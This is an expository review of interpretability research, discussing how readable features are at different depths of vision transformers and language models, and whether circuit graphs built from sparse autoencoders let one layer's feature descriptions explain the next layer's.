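Zimmermann and colleagues looked for an effect of depth by averaging the scores within each layer and calculating the rank correlation between a layer's average and its position. Most networks showed no substantial correlation. The two exceptions were versions of CLIP, in which later layers scored better. The same architectures had much smaller correlations when trained on ImageNet alone. The researchers therefore suggest that training on very large datasets might make later layers more interpretable and early ones less so.

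The lack of correlation doesn't rule out a dip in the middle layers, because a rank correlation detects only a general rise or fall. If five successive layers scored 85%, 80%, 75%, 80% and 85%, the correlation between score and position would be zero. The study also spread about 84 units per network over many layers, so each layer's average is based on few units.

Larger networks and training sets didn't improve interpretability either. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from about one million to 400 million images, but none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the smallest and oldest of them. Researchers have described GoogLeNet more thoroughly than any other network, so it may give an optimistic picture of the newer ones.

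The 80% average also depends on using extreme images. When the researchers repeated the test on two of the networks with less extreme images, such as ones at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, scores dropped sharply and the easiest units didn't reliably stay easy. A layer can therefore look readable from its top images even though people can't predict how its units respond to more ordinary ones.

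*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) makes it less likely that the lack of progress comes from testing single units, which could miss readable directions that no unit lines up with. It compares SAE features from six vision transformers, using 13,400 responses from 377 people. Four of the networks were foundation models, which learn from very large datasets for general use. These were consistently less interpretable than ordinary supervised networks of the same size, and interpretability didn't correlate with performance on any task the study examined.

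### Early, middle and late layers of a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of square patches and keeps a list of numbers for each. Its layers update these lists, using attention to move information between patches. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers every layer of three such networks: one trained on labelled photographs, one from CLIP, and DINOv2. For each layer, the researchers trained an SAE on the patches' lists of numbers.

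They then rated 640 visualisations per layer, taken at random from SAE features and ordinary neurons, without knowing which was which. Each rating was yes (1), maybe (0.5) or no (0), with a brief explanation. Sixteen students with no expertise in the field did the same task, as a check on whether specialists see patterns that others don't. Both groups found the features more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. Interpretability was generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle ones.

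The researchers also annotated 200 features in each layer of the three networks, about 6,600 in total, and sorted them into 11 categories, including lines, shapes, textures, objects, and features with no common pattern. As in convolutional networks, early layers have more features for simple properties such as colour, while later layers have more for objects and other meaningful content.

One feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners that fit well within a patch, but not corners split between patches. "L-corner" therefore describes it less well than it described the toy convolutional unit, whose weights slide across the whole image. Suppose a corner occupies 8×8 pixels, each patch is 16×16, and the feature fires only if the whole corner is inside one patch. The corner fits at 9 of 16 starting positions in each direction, or 81 of 256 in total. "L-corner" then has a recall of about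 32%, however clear the top images look. "An L-corner that lies within one patch" is accurate and still short.

The second layer contains curve detectors. When the researchers drew curves at different angles, each detector responded consistently to a specific angle, and together the detectors covered all angles. They resemble the family of curve units in InceptionV1, and the researchers found similar circuits behind them. Other features respond to a fixed place in the image, whatever appears there. In early layers, such a feature may cover one row, column or patch, which is easy to describe, but in deeper layers the area is more diffuse.

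In the middle layers, the researchers often found abstract features that took considerable effort to interpret, such as ones for the subtle space between two objects and for vanishing points, where parallel lines in a scene appear to meet. Some middle-layer features are much easier to interpret. One in layer 5, halfway through the 11 layers, responds to the foreheads of animals that look quite different from each other.

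### What training and depth contribute

Some of what makes a deep layer recognisable may come from the network's structure rather than from what it has learned. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, separated the two by testing the last layer of an 11-layer network under four kinds of training. Every layer applies nine fixed filters, eight of which respond to edges and similar patterns at different orientations, and then mixes the results with a 1×1 convolution. The main version learns only the mixing weights. It learns them without labels, one layer at a time, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most.

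Participants saw a group of 24 images from one end of a channel's activation range. They then chose which of two other groups, one from the same end and one from the opposite end, matched it. Between 44 and 48 people did the task for each network, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 33 to 38 who passed every attention check.

| Training | Accuracy in layer 11 | Share recognised, if people otherwise guessed |
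|---|---|---|
| All layers on one million labelled images | 96% | 92% |
| All layers on 10,000 unlabelled images | 87% | 74% |
| None | 68% | 36% |
| Last layer only, without labels | 60% | 20% |

The last column assumes that people either recognised the pattern or guessed between the two groups. Training only the last layer wasn't enough, and the layers below also had to learn, since that version did much worse than the main one and slightly worse than the untrained network. The untrained network's result is also a useful warning, and it fits Heap and colleagues' finding that descriptions of random language models can score well.

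For these figures, Passi and colleagues tested only the 50 channels with the highest variance, out of 256, and used only extreme images. Within those 50, people took longer to identify the channels with lower variance, so the remaining 206 might be harder. The experiment shows that a deep layer can contain recognisable features, but not whether features in the layers in between were more or less recognisable.

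Adding layers could also change how readable the existing ones are. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied this with a small drawing task in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. The network receives three numbers, each 0 or 1, which select from three stripe patterns, and has to output an 8×8 picture that adds the selected patterns together. The researchers varied the number of hidden layers from one to seven and their width from 3 to 96 units, with ten random starts for each combination.

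They wanted to know whether each unit in the first hidden layer would specialise in one stripe pattern. Their measure for a unit is

selectivity = largest squared correlation / sum of squared correlations

where each correlation is between the unit's activation and the presence of one pattern. If the three correlations are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the selectivity is 0.81/0.91, or 0.89. If two patterns correlate equally with the unit and the third doesn't correlate at all, it is 0.5. The researchers averaged this over the active units and rescaled it, so that 0 means equal correlation with all three patterns and 1 means correlation with only one. They called a network compositional if its average exceeded 0.6.

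Compositional networks were most common with six units per layer and became rarer as the layers got wider. The best depth was about two to four hidden layers. The result on width is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding of more distinct detectors in a wider AlexNet layer, because they counted detectors, and a wide layer can contain more of them even if a smaller share of its units are specialised.

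The experiment provides little evidence about whether deep layers are readable, because it measures only the first layer while varying how many others follow. The task also makes specialisation easy. The input already represents each pattern with a separate number, so a unit can count as specialised by copying one of those numbers, without detecting stripes. The results are also preliminary, since the paper describes its main figure as a placeholder for a larger run.

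Do and colleagues offer a theory that predicts the best architecture for three patterns, six units wide and two layers deep. With W units per layer, P patterns and L layers, they claim that the compositional share ρ of all successful solutions satisfies

ρ ≤ W! / [(W − P)! × W^(P(L−1))]

For W = 6, P = 3 and L = 2, this gives 120/216, or 0.56. The paper's table gives 0.0026, which matches the formula if the exponent is PL instead. The paper also argues that ρ approaches 1 for this architecture, which is inconsistent with both limits. The measured preference for narrow layers may still be real, but this derivation doesn't explain it.

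### Language models and changing scores

For language models, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simulation score. OpenAI ran the project and released explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. It reported that GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did, and that scores improved when the researchers trained models with different activation functions. A neuron may therefore be unreadable partly because of the network's design and partly because of the limits of whoever writes the description.

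Later scores often measure something else, so combining them into one trend is risky. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version of the simulation score that is the correlation between predicted and real activations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a newer method, in which a model predicts only whether each text activates the feature, and the score is the share of correct answers.

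Suppose a feature's activations on six texts are 10, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and a judge correctly identifies the three that activate it. The newer score is 100%. But if the judge predicts the same strength for all three, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is only 0.55. A higher score in a newer paper therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the description is better or the layer is easier to describe.

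*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for recognising texts that activate a feature and 0.76 for recognising the right tokens. These are overall medians, so accuracy could still differ greatly between layers. One of the paper's examples is a feature from layer 15 of Llama 3.2 1B, at the end of the network. The feature's description begins with "a wide variety of conversational and narrative fragments", then lists idioms, filler words and references to people, places and actions. This description may be accurate, but it excludes so little text that it would be hard to use to explain what the model does next.

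There are a few signs of how language models change with depth. Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of trained models activate on a wider range of words, so a description that names a single word should work less often there. The vision transformer researchers also compare their abstract middle-layer features to similar observations in language models. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models (2025)* describes an SAE that draws on several layers at once. Its U-shaped curve across layers shows how much weight each layer receives, not how readable the layers are. GPT-4o scores readability separately, rating individual features from 1 to 5.

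### Why the middle layers might score lower

The vision transformer study's two examples of difficult middle-layer features both have good plain descriptions, "the space between two objects" and "a vanishing point". The difficulty there is noticing the pattern. These examples count against the simplest explanation of the dip in vision transformers, that people lack words for what the middle layers detect. Words clearly do matter in AlexNet, where Network Dissection's vocabulary lowers the scores of the first layer most. The vision transformer study also found features that were hard to describe concisely, although the images that activated them had a clear pattern.

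If the dip occurs because people lack words for the features, it should disappear in a task that requires no words. Zimmermann and colleagues used such a task, but their rank correlations can't detect a dip. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* used two tasks. In one, people predicted where a feature would fire on a new image, and in the other they described what it represented. The networks ranked in much the same order on both tasks. Difficulty putting features into words is therefore unlikely to be the main reason some networks are harder to interpret than others. It may not be the main reason some layers are harder to interpret either, but a ranking of networks can't establish that.

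Another possibility is that middle features are halfway between shapes and objects. The ambiguous units in mixed3b, which seem partway to detecting body parts, fit this explanation. So does the shift in vision transformers from colours and lines to objects, since people have familiar names for both ends of that range. AlexNet fits less well, because its lowest share is in layer 2, where the labels are mostly colours and textures, and the share has already recovered by layer 3. The vanishing point is a property of a whole scene's layout, not something halfway to an object. This explanation therefore probably covers some of the difficult features, but not all of them.

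If the middle layers score badly because of superposition, where neurons mix several features, the dip should shrink once an SAE separates those features. In the vision transformers, SAE features scored higher than neurons in every layer, so mixing probably lowers the neurons' scores. But the middle layers' features were still harder to interpret, which suggests that mixing isn't the whole cause.

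The dip may have occurred because the SAEs worked less well in the middle layers. Deeper layers generally needed more features, or more of them active at a time, to reach the same reconstruction error, though the last two layers needed fewer. This is roughly what we would expect if incomplete separation caused the dip. However, the researchers accepted an SAE at any layer only if its error was below 15% of the variation. But Korznikov and colleagues showed with artificial data that low error doesn't prove good separation. Training larger SAEs on the middle layers and repeating the blind ratings would be a more direct test.

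Zimmermann and colleagues considered a related idea, that larger networks might be easier to read because they have enough units to give each feature its own. Their results didn't support it, but that is weak evidence against superposition, because a larger network may also learn more features and so have just as many per unit.

The remaining explanation is that the pictures suit some layers better than others, and there is evidence that the way features are displayed affects how readable a layer seems. Early features in a vision transformer often activate on only a few patches, sometimes just one, so a whole image reveals little about them. The researchers report that these features seemed uninterpretable until they displayed those patches on their own.

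Each visualisation also included the class of the most activating images and the result of a "logit lens", which treats a feature as if it were already at the output and lists the classes it would make more likely. Both were especially informative for late features. Close-ups and class names are not well suited to a feature that responds to the space between two objects, because a close-up of the most active patch may show only background and a class name identifies an object rather than the gap beside it.

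The choice of visualisation therefore probably caused at least part of the dip, but we can't tell how much from the ratings, because every layer received the same aids. Researchers could test this by showing the same middle features with and without patches and class names, or by adding a view that marks the surrounding objects. If raters then recognised the gaps and vanishing points as easily as corners, the layer would have been readable all along. If they still disagreed about what the images had in common, mixed or halfway features would be the better explanation.

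## Whether one layer's description explains the next

Even if every layer of a network can be described in plain sentences, one layer's descriptions may not explain the next layer's. Suppose one layer has a unit for "green" and a unit for "round", each outputting 1 when its property is present. A unit in the next layer, with a weight of 1 from each and a bias of −1.5, is named "Granny Smith apple". All three names might pass a test on photographs. But the two lower names and the weights imply only "something green and round", which also covers limes and peas. Either the name is too narrow and the test included few limes, or the unit has other inputs that nobody has described.

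In a chain of descriptions, someone who has one layer's sentences and the weights to the next layer should be able to work out the next layer's sentences. A true sentence for every unit is not enough for this, because whether the next unit fires depends on how large its inputs are, as with the toy corner unit. The lower layer's sentences must therefore also cover weak activations and give some idea of strength.

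### How clauses and losses add up

Suppose every feature combines four features from the layer below. Describing a feature five layers up using only the names of bottom-layer features takes 4⁵ = 1,024 clauses, because each step down replaces every clause with four. If the reader already knows the names of the features one layer down, four clauses are enough.

This saving depends on the names of lower-layer features being accurate, since each name replaces a full definition. If the "L-corner" unit also fires on crosses, every sentence that uses the name contains the same mistake. The calculation also assumes that four inputs determine each feature. A unit with sixty moderate weights needs sixty clauses, even if all sixty inputs have names. Some layers, however, mostly pass features on. If only two of the five layers combine features, the full expansion has 4² = 16 clauses.

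If each layer's description keeps 95% of the network's behaviour and these fractions multiply across layers, the descriptions of twelve layers together keep 0.95¹², or about 54%. At 99% per layer, they keep about 89%. Keeping 90% overall would require about 99.1% per layer.

Multiplying assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose "behaviour kept" means the share of images on which a layer's description gives the right result, and that one failure anywhere spoils the answer. The total then depends on whether the failures fall on the same images:

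| How the failures fall | 95% per layer | 99% per layer |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve layers fail on the same images | 95% | 99% |
| The layers fail independently | 54% | 89% |
| No two layers fail on the same image | 40% | 88% |

The true figure can also fall outside this range, because a later threshold may remove a small error from an earlier layer, or an error may produce activations unlike any used to test the next layer's description. In the second case, that description may fail far more than 5% of the time.

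### Linking features in a vision transformer

The study whose raters found a dip in the middle layers of vision transformers, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, also tried to connect the layers. It builds a graph for one image at a time:

1. Each SAE feature in each of the 11 layers becomes a node. Its value is its average activation over all the image's patches.
2. Each layer gets one more node for the error, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to rebuild.
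3. For a chosen class, the method estimates how much each feature affects the class score through each feature in the next layer.
4. It keeps the k most important features in the last layer. In the layer before, it keeps the k with the strongest links to those, and so on down to the first layer.

The estimate in step 3 is a product:

importance of u → d = (u − u′) × (change in d per unit of u) × (change in the class score per unit of d)

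Here u′ is the median value of feature u over the dataset. If "green" has a value of 3 and a median of 1, each unit of "green" raises "round fruit" by 0.5, and each unit of "round fruit" raises the apple score by 0.4, the link has an importance of 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

These SAEs could miss up to 15% of the variation in a layer. If 11 layers each lost that much and the losses multiplied, only about 17% would be left. Keeping each layer's error as a node in the graph prevents this. The full graph then loses nothing, and a reader can see where the undescribed part matters.

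The graph follows each patch's residual stream (its running list of numbers) but doesn't show what attention or the ordinary units inside each layer do. Averaging over patches also discards their arrangement, so wheels below a window and wheels above it give the same averages unless some feature already records position.

In the circuit for a real photograph of a Granny Smith, with three features per layer, the early layers contain features for green. Round shapes appear in layer 6, round fruits by layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. Most of the strongest links connect nearly identical directions in successive layers, so "green" in one layer explains "green" in the next, which is correct but trivial. The explanation is weakest at the more interesting step from layer 8 to layer 9, where colour and shape are supposed to combine. The researchers report that the error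 node seems to play a significant role there.

A clearer case of composition appears between layers 3 and 4. Two features in layer 3 have cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with a feature in layer 4, and their sum has a similarity of 0.62. This fits the idea that the two combine to form the layer 4 feature, although one other feature in layer 3 has a similarity of 0.68 by itself.

The method can also trace what activates a feature instead of what produces a class. For a detector of upper-half curves, colour-contrast features in layer 0 form a line detector in layer 1, lines form a curve in layer 2, and curves and lines together form the detector in layer 3. This resembles the curve circuit in InceptionV1, and each layer's description plausibly follows from the ones below. The descriptions explain less in the circuit for a street sign. The lettering activates a stripe feature in layer 0,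 then one for diagonal lines, then one for curves, and from layer 3 onward, features for letters and numerals. Each name may be accurate, but "stripes" gives no reason to expect "diagonal lines" next, or "curves" after that. The rest of the explanation must come from other inputs or from how the lines are arranged.

### What the circuit scores measure

The researchers tested circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. Faithfulness is how much of the network's behaviour is kept when only the circuit is left to act:

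faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with nothing) / (score with the full graph − score with nothing)

If the class score is 10 with the full graph, 2 with everything removed and 9.5 with only the circuit kept, the faithfulness is (9.5 − 2)/(10 − 2), or about 94%.

Causality measures the links inside the circuit. The researchers remove the circuit's features in one layer and record the percentage by which the activations of the circuit's features in later layers fall. If a later feature's activation drops from 10 to 4.6, the fall is 54%. They average these percentages over layers and features.

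The table compares their circuits with randomly chosen features and with Cross-Layer Attribution, an earlier method that picks features for their effect on the layers above rather than on the final answer. (The researchers had to rebuild that method from its published description.)

| | Supervised network | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faithfulness** | | | |
| Residual replacement model | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
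| Cross-Layer Attribution | 56.3% | 41.3% | 36.7% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| **Causality** | | | |
| Residual replacement model | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Cross-Layer Attribution | 57.2% | 54.8% | 55.1% |
| Random features | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |

A circuit can therefore contain the features that determine the answer even though its links account for only about half of those features' activity. The rest must come from elsewhere, such as features outside the circuit or the error. Cross-Layer Attribution's links are as strong or slightly stronger, but the features it selects preserve much less of the answer.

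Each of these figures is an average over circuits of many sizes, from no features to every feature, with results above 100% cut to 100%. None of them describes the small circuits that people can read. Some layers have more than 3,000 features, so a circuit with three per layer is near the bottom of the size range, and its faithfulness may be much lower than 94%. Small circuits probably also lower the causality score, since removing three features leaves many others to keep the later ones active.

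A third metric, completeness, measures how much of the class score disappears when the circuit is removed. The circuits reach 99.6% or more, but random circuits reach 78–90%, so this test is too easy to be very informative.

A more direct test is to change a network in a way that its circuit suggests. In the circuit for "freight car", the final feature depends on features for graffiti, containers and wheels. Graffiti often appears on freight cars but doesn't make something a freight car. For each of seven classes, the researchers used a single image to identify one such misleading feature, then removed it. The network's score for distinguishing the real object from things that often appear with it rose from 0.854 to 0.904 (1 is perfect), while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. The features' names therefore predicted the effect of removing them, at least for late features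 with an obvious meaning.

### Concepts linked across a whole class

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis had drawn a similar graph without SAEs in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024). Their graph covers a class of images rather than a single image. For each layer, the method divides images of the class into regions with similar activations, then groups similar regions from different images. The centre of each group is a "concept", which people name by looking at the group's regions.

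To link an early concept to a later one, the method finds the direction in the early layer that separates the early concept's regions from random images. It then takes the later concept's regions and checks whether a small push in that direction would bring the later layer's activations closer to the later concept. The weight of the link is the share of regions where it would. A weight of 0.9 means the push helps in nine regions out of ten, but it might help only slightly each time. The residual replacement model's importance scores do account for the size of the effect.

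For the class "tow truck" in VGG-16, "wheels" and "asphalt" in layer 8 lead to "wheel on the road" in layer 9. This is close to the ideal case, in which a layer's description follows from the descriptions in the layer below. For the class "jay" in GoogLeNet, a late "bird" concept draws on bird parts, but also on tree branches and background. The label "bird" describes the regions in that group well, but it leaves out the branches and background that contribute to it.

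In three networks where Kowal and colleagues analysed every layer, the number of concepts per class peaked at about 20, some 30–40% of the way through the network, and fell to about two at the end, typically the object and its background. The branching factor, or number of connections per concept, ranged from 5 to 15 before also falling to about two. Expanding a concept's description through five layers would produce 3,125 clauses with five connections per concept, and 759,375 with 15. But with only about 20 concepts in a layer, nearly all the clauses would be repeats. A short glossary for each layer would be much more useful to a reader, provided its entries were accurate.

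Two checks support the graph. Suppressing the concepts lowered accuracy faster than suppressing random directions, and concepts with stronger paths to the class tended to give higher class scores. Neither check measures how much of the network's behaviour would remain if only the graph were kept, so there is no figure to compare with the 94%.

### Does composing functions compose meanings?

The graphs depend on the assumption that a network builds concepts out of other concepts. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that nobody has justified this assumption. A network composes functions, since each layer transforms the output of the one before, but this doesn't imply that the intermediate outputs have meanings or that later meanings are built from earlier ones. For example, the rotated AlexNet gave the same answers as the original, although its units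 matched far fewer concepts.

Duede separates two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, a pattern of activity represents something if it helps produce the right behaviour. In the relational sense, it must correspond to some aspect of the world. One of his examples is a network that predicts the energy released when a material forms. Its developers observed that early layers group chemical elements much as the periodic table does, while later layers reflect interactions between elements, and concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede thinks they assumed that the layers carry such content but did not show it.

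He considers three defences of concept composition:

- **Networks resemble the visual cortex, which detects increasingly complex things.** Duede replies that this begs the question, and that the cortex also has about ten times as much feedback as forward flow, which these networks lack.
- **Heatmaps show networks using meaningful parts, such as an eagle's beak.** He replies that a heatmap fits many explanations. The network may rely on a statistical shortcut, such as the blurred background common in wildlife photographs, and inactive units may matter as much as active ones.
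- **The layered structure itself composes concepts.** Buckner, another philosopher, describes a network's abstract concepts as "hierarchically composed all the way down". Duede compares the layers to a photograph of a painting of an orchard. The photograph may preserve information about the orchard, but it represents the painting. Tiny changes to an image can also produce confident wrong answers, which suggests that layers don't preserve information reliably anyway.

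Duede is right that a network's structure can't settle whether one layer's description explains the next. His case against the empirical evidence is narrower, because it deals mainly with heatmaps. The handmade curve circuit in InceptionV1 is much stronger evidence. Its weights were set from a description of how lines form curves, and they produced units much like the original ones, so for curves the description of one layer did produce the next. Duede also argues that if every unit helps to represent everything, retraining would change each unit's role, so there is no reason to expect units with stable meanings. However, similar curve detectors appear in several separately trained networks, which is evidence against this argument, at least for simple shapes.

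His conclusion is about what we may assume of any given network, so a few good circuits don't overturn it. A more general reply would be that networks succeed by exploiting regularities, often the same ones people use. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, discuss a version of this called the weak principle of explanatory optimism, which holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system with the right kind of implicit knowledge. But they present it as a conjecture, so it explains why someone might expect concepts to compose without showing that they do.

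### Writing systems with known parts

This is hard to test with photographs because nobody knows the correct list of parts, but Korean writing has a known list. Each syllable is written as a block made of an initial consonant, a vowel and often a final consonant. The block for "han", for example, combines the letters for h, a and n. The Hangul Fonts Dataset contains all 11,172 possible blocks (19 initial consonants × 21 vowels × 28 endings, counting no final consonant as one) in each of 35 fonts. The blocks fall into a few geometric types, depending for instance on whether the vowel goes beside or below the first consonant.

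In the paper that introduced the dataset, networks with three hidden layers were trained to identify one of the three signs. The best reached 97–98% accuracy, compared with 58–73% for a simple linear classifier on the pixels. One analysis looked for the known structure inside the networks by grouping similar activations and comparing the groups with the true labels. Another checked whether a small number of units was enough to identify each part. The layers contained structure related to the geometric types, but the composition of blocks from signs wasn't evident.

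A network can therefore become accurate on data made entirely of parts without an obvious layer of units that represent those parts. This supports Duede's caution, though the test was harsh because each network had to identify only one sign per block. A network trained on initial consonants had little need to represent the other signs. The networks were also fully connected, so they didn't apply the same weights at every position, as image networks do to detect the same part anywhere. And their units might have represented strokes or fragments of signs, which the labels don't cover.

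Li (2024) ran a related test with CChar, a dataset of 6,840 Chinese characters with labelled hierarchies of parts. The models had to produce the hierarchy themselves. They recognised some components larger than strokes, but their compositional reasoning wasn't robust. Guidance from concepts was important for learning the hierarchies, which makes it less likely that a network trained only to classify would learn them.

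### When two routes must give the same description

Gauderis and colleagues turn the idea of a chain into a formal condition. They separate a model's syntax (its parts and how they connect) from its semantics (the functions those parts compute). A reader could describe a part by its place in the wiring, or by observing what its function does. The condition is that both routes lead to the same description:

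I_S = I_C ∘ ⟦·⟧

Here ⟦·⟧ maps a part to the function it computes, I_C maps a function to a description, and I_S maps a part directly to a description. The diagram commutes when both routes give the same description. For the corner unit with two positive weights, the wiring gives "a vertical line from above meets a horizontal line from the right, whatever else is there", and observing the unit on every possible shape gives the same description. If someone instead labels the unit "L-corner", testing it on a cross shows that the label is wrong, because the unit responds to the cross too.

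An empty description such as "a mathematical function" can also satisfy this condition, since it is true of every part. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add compositional faithfulness, which requires that someone could rebuild each part's function, to within a tolerance ε, from its description. The residual replacement model doesn't meet this standard because it gives the strength of a link on only one image, and rebuilding the function would require a rule that covers other images too.

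According to Gauderis and colleagues, rebuilding every part also recovers the behaviour of the whole. That is true when the parts are exact, but if each part is only accurate to within a tolerance, errors can accumulate across layers. Suppose each of twelve layers adds an error of 0.01. If each layer also doubles the errors it receives, the final error can reach 0.01 × (2¹² − 1), or about 41, but if each layer halves them, it stays below 0.02. Bounding the final error therefore requires both a tolerance for each part and a limit on how much the layers amplify errors.

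Under the framework, the best description is the shortest one that is faithful enough. Accepting more error allows a shorter description, so the reader chooses how much accuracy to give up for brevity. Length has two components: the information needed to specify the parts and their connections, and the information needed to relate the parts to human concepts. Gauderis and colleagues calculate the first component for a small model that takes 64 inputs and identifies an animal and its colour, counting 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or connection.

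| Version of the model | Parts and connections | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate outputs, but colour also uses the animal pathway | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Fully separate animal and colour pathways | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last version is the shortest and the easiest to describe, as one part for animals and one for colours. It is shorter than the middle version whatever number of bits the encoding assigns to each item, because it has fewer weights and fewer connections. But it is not always shorter than the single block. At 80 bits per part or connection, the block would take 2,288 bits and the separate pathways 2,320. The constants can therefore reverse the direction of the result in this comparison, although Gauderis and colleagues, who call their encoding naive, say that the direction matters more than the exact constants.

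The number of bits needed to relate parts to human concepts is harder to calculate because it depends on the reader. A simplification that saves 80 bits of wiring makes the explanation worse if its new parts take 100 more bits to explain. Gauderis and colleagues prove that shortening the model always helps if the coding scheme gives shorter codes to the parts people find easier to interpret. But someone has to know which parts those are before choosing the scheme, so descriptions still need to be tested on people.

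They also cite a result on compositional sparsity, which concerns the number of clauses. Any function a computer can calculate efficiently can be split into a manageable number of steps, each with only a few inputs. So in principle, whatever a practical network computes can be written as a chain of short definitions. But the steps might be as small as single logical operations, with no familiar names, and they needn't match the trained network's layers.
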